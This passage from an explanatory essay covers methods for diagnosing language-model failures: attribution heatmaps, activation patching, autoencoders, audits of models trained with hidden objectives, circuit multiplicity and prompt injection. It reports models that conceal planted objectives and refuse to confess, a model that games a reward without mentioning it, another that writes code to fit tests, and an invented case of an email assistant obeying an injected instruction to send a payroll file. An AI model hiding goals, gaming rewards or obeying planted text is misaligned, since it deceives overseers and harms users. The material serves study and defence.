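Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried the method on 926 failures of small open models on four standard benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. For each failure, four language models proposed the first token at which the output had gone wrong, and people checked the proposals. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would correct the run. They also required the model to have given the wrong token a clearly higher probability, with a logit difference of more than 1, or odds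 of about 2.7 to 1. The lost budget case would not have qualified, because the model gave the right file a higher probability and the wrong one was sampled by chance.

Most failures did not qualify either. The researchers found a usable pair of tokens for 41% of the mathematical failures, about 20% of those in coding and instruction following, and 17% of those in agent tasks. They discarded 68% of the agent-task failures because they found no single token whose replacement made the run succeed. In some of these, the model may have been too weak to finish the task. In others, the error may have built up over many steps, a kind of failure that Tan and colleagues leave to future work.

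They displayed the shares as a heatmap over the prompt. When the heatmap gave no clue, they built a graph of how the contributions passed from layer to layer. For instruction following, coding and agent tasks, the heatmap alone revealed a pattern in most of the usable cases. The method worked less well for mathematics, and many failures stayed unexplained even with the graph. In one case, a model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 was about 1.4 and then chose the wrong next digit. A researcher could probably explain that error only by following the calculation through individual neurons. Attribution showed something in about 18 of 21 instruction-following failures, 12 of 19 coding failures and 5 of 16 mathematical ones, judging by how many cases the annotators classified in their first round.

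In the most common pattern, the model gave too little weight to words in the prompt that mattered. A user asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, but the smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The word "commas" in the request hardly made the comma less likely in that model, but it clearly did in a model about seven times larger.

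To test for causation, the researchers masked the words with the highest shares in 60 failures. Masking 1.7 tokens on average was enough to change the model's first choice in every case. This is limited evidence because any choice other than the wrong token counted as success, and the researchers compared the method with other attribution methods but not with masking random words. People can also interpret the heatmaps differently. Before discussing their definitions, two annotators agreed on whether attribution explained a failure in 71% of instruction-following cases, 50% of mathematical ones and 47% of coding ones. After the discussion, they agreed in 88% of a set of coding cases.

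### Attribution without access to the acting model

Outside auditors usually cannot compute any of this, because the developer keeps the weights. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, run a similar calculation on small open models that read the agent's trajectory afterwards. The auditor also supplies a question, since one action can depend on several parts of the trajectory. For example, when an airline's agent cancels a booking, the decision rests on the airline's policy and the passenger's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the passenger's request.

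The software shows a small model the trajectory and a choice between what the agent did and an alternative that lacks the element in question, such as proceeding without that booking number. It measures how strongly the model's preference depends on each token. It then raises the scores of tokens related to the auditor's question and combines the scores for each step. Three small models do this independently. If they all rank the same step first, the software reports that step. Otherwise, another language model chooses among their top candidates.

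On 1,041 test questions, the system identified the right source step 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that received the trajectory and the question directly. It took 7.4 seconds per question on one graphics processor, compared with 10.5 seconds for the fastest commercial model. Both systems recovered the complete chain of intermediate steps in only about 30% of cases.

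Liu and colleagues state that their method traces an action to the visible trajectory and not to causes inside the acting model. One of their results supports that caution. In tests where the acting model was open, some of the small models ranked the source steps better than the acting model's own calculation did, even though they agreed less well with its choice of actions. This suggests that the scores measure what an attentive reader would pick out rather than what caused the action, since GPT-5.6 drafted the answer key by reading the trajectories and people then checked it. In the budget case, the method would probably point to the line from March, which an auditor could also find by reading the record.

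### Swapping internal states between runs

Activation patching tests an activation's influence by experiment instead of estimating it. The investigator runs the original prompt and a copy with one detail changed, saving the activations from both. Here, the detail is whether the note describes the v1 or the v2 figures as out of date. The investigator then repeats the original run, replacing one activation with its counterpart from the altered run. If the answer moves towards that of the altered run, the detail influenced the answer at least partly through that activation.

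Suppose the logit difference between "v2" and "v1" is −2.0 with the original note and −3.5 with the altered one. The investigator overwrites the state at the file name in the note, in layer 14, and the difference falls to −3.2. The share of the effect that passed through this state is

(−3.2 + 2.0) / (−3.5 + 2.0) = 0.8

or 80%, and the failure rate drops from 12% to about 4%. This meets the interventional definition of a cause, with an internal state in the role that the note played earlier.

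Each test takes one run of the network, so testing every position of a 400-token prompt in a network with 30 layers takes 12,000 runs, though an approximation based on gradients can quickly estimate where to look. Preparing the prompts is often harder. They should have the same length and differ only in the detail of interest, which is easy with "v1" and "v2", but Tan and colleagues observe that it is often far from simple for real failures. The result shows only where information about the file name passed through the network, not what the network computed from it.

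### Features and attribution graphs

A single activation rarely represents a single concept. Networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons because concepts share neurons, which researchers call superposition. For example, the concept of an outdated document may be spread over thousands of activations that also help represent French verbs.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo the mixing. Researchers train it to rewrite each list of activations as a sum,

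activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength with which that feature is present. The training rewards accurate sums and discourages the use of many features at once. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is strongest and give it a label. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating, whether literal or figurative.

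Researchers can test whether a feature causes a behavior by strengthening or weakening the feature and watching the output. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In the budget case, an engineer who found a feature for superseded documents could weaken it and count the wrong deletions, then repeat the test with contracts and emails.

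An attribution graph connects features across a model's layers and estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, and then one for Austin. The graph's connections are estimates based on slopes, as in contrastive attribution, so an investigator still has to confirm the important ones by intervening.

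These methods take much more work than a heatmap. Researchers have to train a new autoencoder for each model, the graphs usually work only on short prompts, and reading them takes expertise. The methods also find only some of a model's features, so the feature that mattered in a given failure may be one that nobody has found. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

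### Describing activations in prose

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's introduction for general readers, concedes that features and graphs "don't speak for themselves". Anthropic's newer method turns an activation into a paragraph of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method works.

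1. The software records the activations at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives them in place of a word and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers.
4. Training adjusts both copies so that the reconstruction gets closer.

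The idea is that a description from which someone can rebuild the activations must contain much of the information in them. The researchers measure success as

1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average)

which is 0 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect one. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on ordinary summaries and penalised it for drifting from normal text. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

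Researchers can test whether a description captures something that affects the model's output by editing the description. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two sets of activations to the model's activations at that point. The edit worked about half the time, producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house", and some of the results were odd.

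A second experiment gives better evidence, because the edit did not contain the expected answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that the scoring rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference to the model's activations, it gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change to the activations.

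In Anthropic's tests before the release of Opus 4.6, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The method's descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model switched to it. In one case, they mentioned it before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers guessed that some training examples had paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

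In the other case, testers rigged a tool for running code to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. From the transcript alone, this could have been an attempt to mislead the user. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before the tool ran and then relied on its own result. A separately built attribution graph showed features for an answer ending in 91 outweighing one for an answer ending in 92. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive, which seems the better reading but is still an interpretation.

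The method takes a lot of compute. It requires reinforcement learning on two large models for each model studied, and then a separate description for every activation. Each description can run to 500 tokens, so describing one layer's activations across a 12,000-token trajectory could take 6 million tokens of generated text.

### Searching for a planted fault

Case studies show that a method can work, but not how often it does. To measure that, researchers plant faults so that they know the cause in advance. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a secret objective, and three of the teams found it. Amodei cites the exercise as practical experience with interpretability because some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

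The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers had trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this.

In later experiments with automated auditors, Bricken and colleagues (2025) found that an agent could solve the case with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. This raised a doubt about how the tools had helped, because the autoencoder may have worked partly by letting the agent search for incriminating text.

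Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with natural language autoencoders whose training data did not include the documents. With these, their auditing agent could find the root cause without searching any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the researchers had trained the natural language autoencoder just before the middle layer, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An investigator of an unfamiliar failure wouldn't know which layer to choose. Agents that could search only the early training data found the fictional paper almost immediately by looking for "reward model", and the autoencoder gave them no further advantage.

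All these experiments used one planted model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or scepticism about laws on AI. They trained half the models on examples of the behaviour and half on documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as successful if any of its ten final guesses was right.

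The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The effect of adding a tool that reads or changes activations depended on how the model had been trained.

| Model learned the behaviour from | Training against confession | Average change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Examples | Milder | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
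| Examples | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The four changes almost exactly cancel out. Tools that work from the outside did much better. The most successful uses a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continues as plain text, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. But on the hardest models, those that had learned from examples and then received the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

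Some gains were much larger than average. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to the subject of regulation. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but in 15 with each of two outside tools.

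Sometimes a tool produced the right clue and the investigator didn't use it. One model secretly wrote code to fit the test cases instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this gap to narrow as investigating models improve. The investigator here, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, so the benchmark may understate how useful the internal tools are. The benchmark's task also differs slightly from diagnosis, because the investigator has to discover an unknown behaviour, while someone who has lost a budget already knows what went wrong and wants to know why.

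### Long records, false descriptions and artificial faults

Agents produce records that are too long for many tools. The agent tasks that Tan and colleagues studied averaged about 12,400 tokens, while one popular interpretability package has a default limit of 2,048 for the same family of models. Tan and colleagues made their graphs practical to compute by processing many targets at once and treating each token's state as a single unit. Even so, doubling the prompt from 754 to 1,508 tokens raised the time for a model with 8 billion weights from 3.0 to 13.3 seconds.

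Another response is to examine only part of the record, but this can miss the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens per response to detect whether a model internally represented that it was being tested. On one test, in which the model could blackmail an engineer, this method detected that the model suspected a test less often than reading its words did. The model had written its suspicion in a short passage that the sample mostly missed, and descriptions of neighbouring tokens gave no sign of it.

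A more basic problem is that an explanation can sound convincing and be wrong. Natural language autoencoders regularly generate made-up details. Given a text about Korean history, one autoencoder's output included a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more often true. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because there is no original against which to check claims about what the model represents internally.

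They reply by testing such claims indirectly. If the descriptions track whether a model represents its situation as a test, mentions of testing should become rarer when researchers make the prompts more realistic, and more frequent when they push the activations towards the idea of being tested. Both happened, though some differences were too small to distinguish from noise. This supports using the descriptions to compare groups of transcripts, but it doesn't establish that a particular description of a particular failure is correct. An investigator still needs an edit that changes the outcome to establish that.

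Critics also suspect that planted faults are easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues, who created their behaviours through narrow extra training, acknowledge this concern. Earlier research had shown that such training leaves a small, readable trace in the activations, and a fault that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be more diffuse. Defenders can point to the foreign-language replies and the misreported sum, which nobody planted in the model. These examples are encouraging, but Anthropic chose which cases to publish and did not say how many failures its tools left unexplained.

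Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers should not count on interpretability to certify a model as safe. The tools leave part of every activation unexplained, so a researcher who finds no sign of deception cannot tell whether there is none or the tool missed it. He doubted that outside testing would become highly reliable either, and recommended interpretability as one safeguard among several. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes his team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems. The team now measures progress on tasks with a checkable result and tries simple methods before elaborate ones.

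Nanda's objection applies most strongly to Amodei's hope for a general scan. It matters less after a known failure, when the investigator has a specific output to explain and can test each proposed cause. If weakening one feature reduced wrong deletions across budgets, contracts and emails without making the assistant worse at other tasks, an engineer would have good reason to act on that finding. Another explanation of the same network might still pass the same test.

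## The view that many failures have no single cause

Some researchers argue that many failures have no single cause, inside or outside the network. They cite accidents that required several conditions at once, networks that compensate for a lost component, small networks with thousands of valid explanations, and models that change their output when someone rewords the prompt. These arguments support different conclusions, and some still allow for a good deal of diagnosis.

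### Accidents that need several conditions

Hospitals, power plants and other hazardous systems have backups, training and procedures that keep most mistakes from doing harm. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook, a physician who wrote about patient safety, argues that a catastrophe happens only when several small failures combine, each necessary but not sufficient alone. He calls attributing an accident to a root cause "fundamentally wrong" and thinks the habit reflects a social need to blame something specific.

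Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies his argument to software outages. Engineers often settle for one cause because they are uncomfortable discussing mistakes and want the investigation to end, or because the full story is too complex to keep in mind. Companies may also have an interest in which condition is named as the cause. Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, and according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with generative AI. Amazon said that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. Even on Amazon's account, that outage had at least two conditions: the engineer's action and the source of the inaccurate information.

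The lost budget fits Cook's description. The assistant had read an outdated note, the file listing showed no dates, nothing required confirmation, and nobody had made a backup. But every event has many necessary conditions, so a long list of them proves little by itself. Cook's treatise states general principles and reports no measurements that would test them.

The argument is stronger when the conditions interact. When the engineer shrank the prompt in the budget case, removing the March line cut the wrong deletions by 74%, and adding file dates cut them by 85%. These reductions total 159% because most of the failures occurred only when the stale line was present and the dates were missing, so either change would have prevented them. Nobody can therefore divide the failures into a percentage due to the note and a percentage due to the listing.

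The engineer can still rank the contributing factors by how much changing each one alone lowers the failure rate, but the ranking applies only to the current system. For example, once the listing shows dates, removing the March line can help in at most the 2% of runs that still fail.

Cook would doubt the value of either repair. He argues that blocking the last step before an accident achieves little, because a system's hidden flaws keep changing and the same combination is unlikely to recur. He also argues that added safeguards make the system more complex. His argument about recurrence is more convincing for hospitals than for language models. A model's weights stay the same until the developer replaces them, and many users run identical copies, so a combination that fails 12% of the time will keep failing.

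Some failures need fewer conditions than Cook's account suggests. In 2025, Anthropic found three faults in its serving software, each of which could spoil an answer without the other two. Privacy controls and weak evaluations helped the faults last for weeks, but they did not cause the errors themselves, such as a Thai word in an English reply.

Agents may add to the conditions that contribute to a failure. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some companies to let agents respond to outages before any human does. He thinks the agents will often succeed, but that one day they will meet a problem they can't handle and make it worse. The people who step in will have to understand both the original fault and the effects of several failed repairs. Hochstein cites a talk in which OpenAI described how its agents had caused security incidents at OpenAI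 and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by pursuing their goals in ways that no human colleague would. He doesn't claim that the kind of incident he predicts would have no single cause, but it would be hard to investigate because each attempted repair changes the system that investigators need to reconstruct.

If several conditions jointly caused a failure, that supports the claim that it has no single cause. The evidence may still be clear and available, since an investigator may be able to list every condition and measure its effect.

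### Components that replace each other

Researchers usually test a part of a network by ablating it, as Anthropic's engineers did with lines of the system prompt. This can mislead when another part does the same job. Ignoring chance for now, suppose two parts, A and B, each respond to the words "out of date" beside the name of the v2 file.

| Parts at work | File deleted if either part is enough | File deleted if both parts are needed |
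|---|---|---|
| A and B | Wrong | Wrong |
| A only | Wrong | Right |
| B only | Wrong | Right |
| Neither | Right | Right |

In the middle column, an investigator who starts from the top row and removes one part at a time sees no change, and may conclude that neither part matters. Starting from the bottom row and restoring one part at a time reveals both, because each brings the failure back. In the right-hand column, removing either part stops the failure, but restoring only one does not bring it back, so only removal reveals the parts. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives these rules and proposes combining the two procedures. Most existing methods rely on removal, so they tend to miss parts that can each cause the failure alone.

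If either part A or part B is enough to cause the failure, removing only one of them would not have prevented it. The probability of necessity is therefore zero for each, and the failure has no root cause among the network's parts. Someone with a full table of which combinations of parts produce the failure still understands it completely.

Language models contain such backups. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, gives "Mary" a logit 2.57 higher than "John". Three attention heads, units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, help produce the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the difference by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the heads' individual effects.

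Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact network, so more measurements of that kind would not identify the cause. A different experiment can distinguish the two. The researchers measured each attention head's effect once in the intact network and once with the three main heads removed, then ranked the heads by how much the effect had grown. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The figure fell to about 40% when they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depended on removing the right heads. The method needs only a few runs per head instead of one for every combination of heads, but the investigator must already know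 the main components.

Larger models also compensate for disrupted components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual statements, replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from unrelated prompts. When they did this to layers in the middle of the network, later layers compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more. Late layers that normally suppress the leading answer also suppressed it less. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the component that produced it or to the ones that would have replaced it.

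Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation, which they call self-repair, as

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's own contribution

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but its size varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the right answer's logit. They thought it unlikely that a single mechanism could explain this.

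Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a single mechanism can. In their account nothing switches on after the damage. Some units oppose the main signal all the time, in proportion to its strength, and removing the signal also removes the opposition. They express this as

contribution = baseline + slope × strength of the main signal

with a negative slope for a unit that opposes the signal. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion weights on judging statements true or false. Of 81 units that the main signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between fairly well. The researchers had picked units whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, so the rule may not hold as widely elsewhere. If it does, an investigator could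 predict the compensation and correct for it.

Compensation also occurs when researchers impair a component without deleting it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that stored each weight of selected heads in a small model using only 4 bits. The heads still worked, though less well, and other components made up for part of the loss.

If an engineer weakens the feature for superseded documents and the wrong deletions continue, the feature may still have contributed, because backup components may have taken over its role. Correcting the note avoids this problem because the correction reaches every component that reads the note, including the backups.

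### Many explanations of one small network

Interpretability researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces it, and saying what the circuit computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network had only two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, so they could check every candidate circuit.

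An explanation has to state which logic gates the network uses and which neurons implement them. Two explanations conflict if they name different gates or assign the same gates to different neurons. The researchers searched both from gates to neurons and from neurons to gates.

1. They listed every possible circuit, deleted the rest of the network each time and ran what was left. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.
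2. For each circuit, they worked out which gates its neurons could represent. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.6 when one is 1, and 1.2 when both are. If the investigator counts anything above 0.3 as "on", the neuron computes OR. With a threshold of 0.9, it computes AND. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, which makes 45,543 in total.
3. They then started from two known algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the steps. A match counted only if swapping activations between runs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

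As the researchers widened the two layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of one circuit. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one either.

The XOR result is the clearest case of evidence that fits incompatible explanations equally well, but it may not carry over to language models. XOR has only four input combinations, which rule out very little, while a language model handles a vast range of text. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding functions stopped helping after about four. A language model also has far more components, which could allow more explanations. In the last layers of a larger network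 that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

One answer is that many circuits may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five language models with up to 1.4 billion weights on a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should produce D. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and ran the circuit search three times per condition, producing 75 circuits. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of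 many interchangeable circuits. However, copying is an unusually simple behaviour, and they did not test for differences between features inside a component. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Whether different circuits are rival explanations may therefore depend on the task and the method.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested individual neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. Each question took two steps to answer, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to Scar. For each question, he picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba in this example. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.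 In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the change.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure. Yavuz found them in 13 of 15 cases with an original logit difference below 4, and in 4 of 13 cases above that. He chose the cut-off after seeing part of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, investigators should expect several sufficient sets of neurons in cases like the lost budget, where the difference was about 2.

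Stricter criteria can exclude some candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to justify every component it leaves out. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections selected in most runs. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the network swaps the two simplest explanations, so any rule that treats both sides of the symmetry alike must accept both explanations or reject both.

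Some explanations that seem to conflict are compatible because they describe the network at different levels of detail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, independent of what someone wants explained. That is a good reason to stop looking for a single correct description, but it doesn't remove the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues counted, because they had fixed the level of detail and the behaviour in advance.

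### What the failure is compared with

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's output even when repeated runs of each prompt agree. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested language models on the same gene data using two prompts of similar meaning, each asking for a ranked list of 20 genes. Some models produced nearly identical lists for the two prompts, while others produced lists with hardly any genes in common. The lists differed even when repeating each prompt gave very stable results, so random sampling does not explain the differences.

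Older measurements show larger differences between prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. Current models may be less sensitive. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) also cites 2025 work by Hua and colleagues, who showed that rigid rules for extracting answers can make a model look more sensitive than it is. For example, a scoring program that accepts only "B" would mark "Option B" as wrong. This objection is weaker when an agent deletes a file, because people can see which file is gone without extracting an answer.

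Removing a line measures a different effect from correcting it, and if wording matters, each rewording measures another. Suppose the note read "the v2 figures are out of date", and the assistant deleted the wrong file in 12 of 100 runs. Alternatives to this note might give the following results, which are invented for illustration.

| What replaces the line | Wrong deletions in 100 runs | Apparent effect of the original line |
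|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | +9 points |
| "the v2 figures are old" | 7 | +5 points |
| "the v2 figures are obsolete" | 16 | −4 points |

The line caused failures when compared with no line at all, but prevented some when compared with the word "obsolete". Both results are correct, and more runs would not reconcile them, because they measure the line's effect against different baselines. An investigator could separate the effect of content from that of wording by testing 20 versions of the stale remark and 20 of an accurate one. The difference between the two average failure rates estimates the effect of the content, and the variation within each group shows how much the wording matters.

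The same problem arises inside the network. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small model that was choosing between two capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, the 12 neurons caused the answer. But when he gave them the values they had taken on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so although the model needed them to answer, they apparently carried no information specific to Paris.

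Ahmad and colleagues compare interventions by placing each one on a scale. At +1 the component is unchanged, at −1 it takes the value it has on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. Setting a component to zero or to its average can fall almost anywhere on this scale, depending on the prompt, so two researchers who both report an ablation may have made quite different changes.

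Of the three senses of "cannot be traced", this argument comes closest to ambiguous evidence. But here the question is ambiguous, and the investigator can resolve it by specifying what the note is being compared with. That choice depends on the investigation's purpose. An engineer would compare the note with versions that the office could realistically have written, while someone assigning blame might compare it with the note that a careful colleague should have left.

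### Repairing a failure without a unique explanation

The usual practical reply is that engineers can repair a system without a unique explanation of the failure, as long as they can change something and measure an improvement. Méloux and colleagues themselves allow that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts behaviour well or helps people control it. For example, an engineer can add dates to the file listing without deciding whether the assistant gave too much weight to "out of date" or too little to "March".

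The engineer could still test which explanation is right. If the assistant ignores dates, removing "March" from the note should barely change its failure rate. If it considers the date but gives too much weight to "out of date", removing "March" should make it fail more often. The engineer can run both versions of the note, then repeat the comparison with contracts and emails. If rival explanations predict the same results in every case that anyone cares about, choosing between them does not change the repair.

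The existence of several explanations can still matter to someone who has to rely on one of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* examines what happens when a company files a circuit as evidence for an audit. If equally defensible choices of method produce circuits that behave differently, the auditor can't tell whether another competent analyst would have filed the same one. Méloux and colleagues could count the alternatives only because their network was tiny, so an auditor of a commercial model would not know how many explanations are missing from the file.

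## The view that security should not depend on diagnosis

Some security researchers want to build agents so that a failure does little damage even if nobody explains it. They expect a model to sometimes do the wrong thing for reasons no one can establish, so they put the protection in conventional software around it. Their main concern is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that the model follows as if it came from the user.

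In an invented example, a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and send the summary to her manager, Dana. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the company's payroll file to an outside address. If the assistant is a simple loop around one model, it will sometimes open the file and send it. As with EchoLeak, an investigator might never learn why the model complied, but according to this view, protecting the file does not require knowing why.

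### How conventional security uses causes

Conventional software security does depend on diagnosis. A well-known example is SQL injection, an attack named after the language programs use to send commands to databases. A vulnerable program inserts whatever a visitor types into a web form directly into a command, so a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. An engineer who discovers such an attack proceeds roughly as follows.

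1. She reproduces the attack and traces it to the line of code that pastes in the text.
2. She replaces that line with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.
3. She adds a test that submits the hostile text and checks that nothing happens.
4. She looks for other lines that build commands by pasting and replaces those too.

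After the last step, she can declare her program safe from this class of attack, including versions nobody has tried yet, because the cause is a kind of line in the code and she can find every instance of it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection has no such repair. David C, its technical director for platforms research, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. The user's request and the stranger's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the outside text and train the model to give it less authority, but this only adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the weakness "instruction boundary collapse" and counts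 it among six basic ways in which agents fail.

In one sense, researchers have diagnosed prompt injection well, because they know why the whole class of attacks exists. But they have no fix for that cause, and they usually can't explain why one particular message worked when a similar one did not.

Retraining can lower the failure rate. Suppose the assistant obeys the stranger's instruction 5% of the time, and retraining cuts this to 0.5%. If each message is an independent attempt, a stranger who needed 50 messages for a 92% chance of success now needs 500. This improvement may deter some attackers, but one who sends enough messages will probably still succeed.

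The regression test from step 3 also loses most of its value, because it covers only one wording. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tried six types of injected text on a small open model. The model obeyed one type in half of 24 trials and another in none, so it could have passed a test on the second type and still obeyed the first. Detection-based defences, which try to recognise hostile text, have also often failed once testers adapted their attacks to them.

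### Treating the model as an untrusted component

The alternative is to assume that the model may output anything and to control what happens next. David C describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its power on behalf of someone who has less. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view they can only limit the damage a language model does. He advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If they can't accept the worst outcome, they may have to do the job without a language model.

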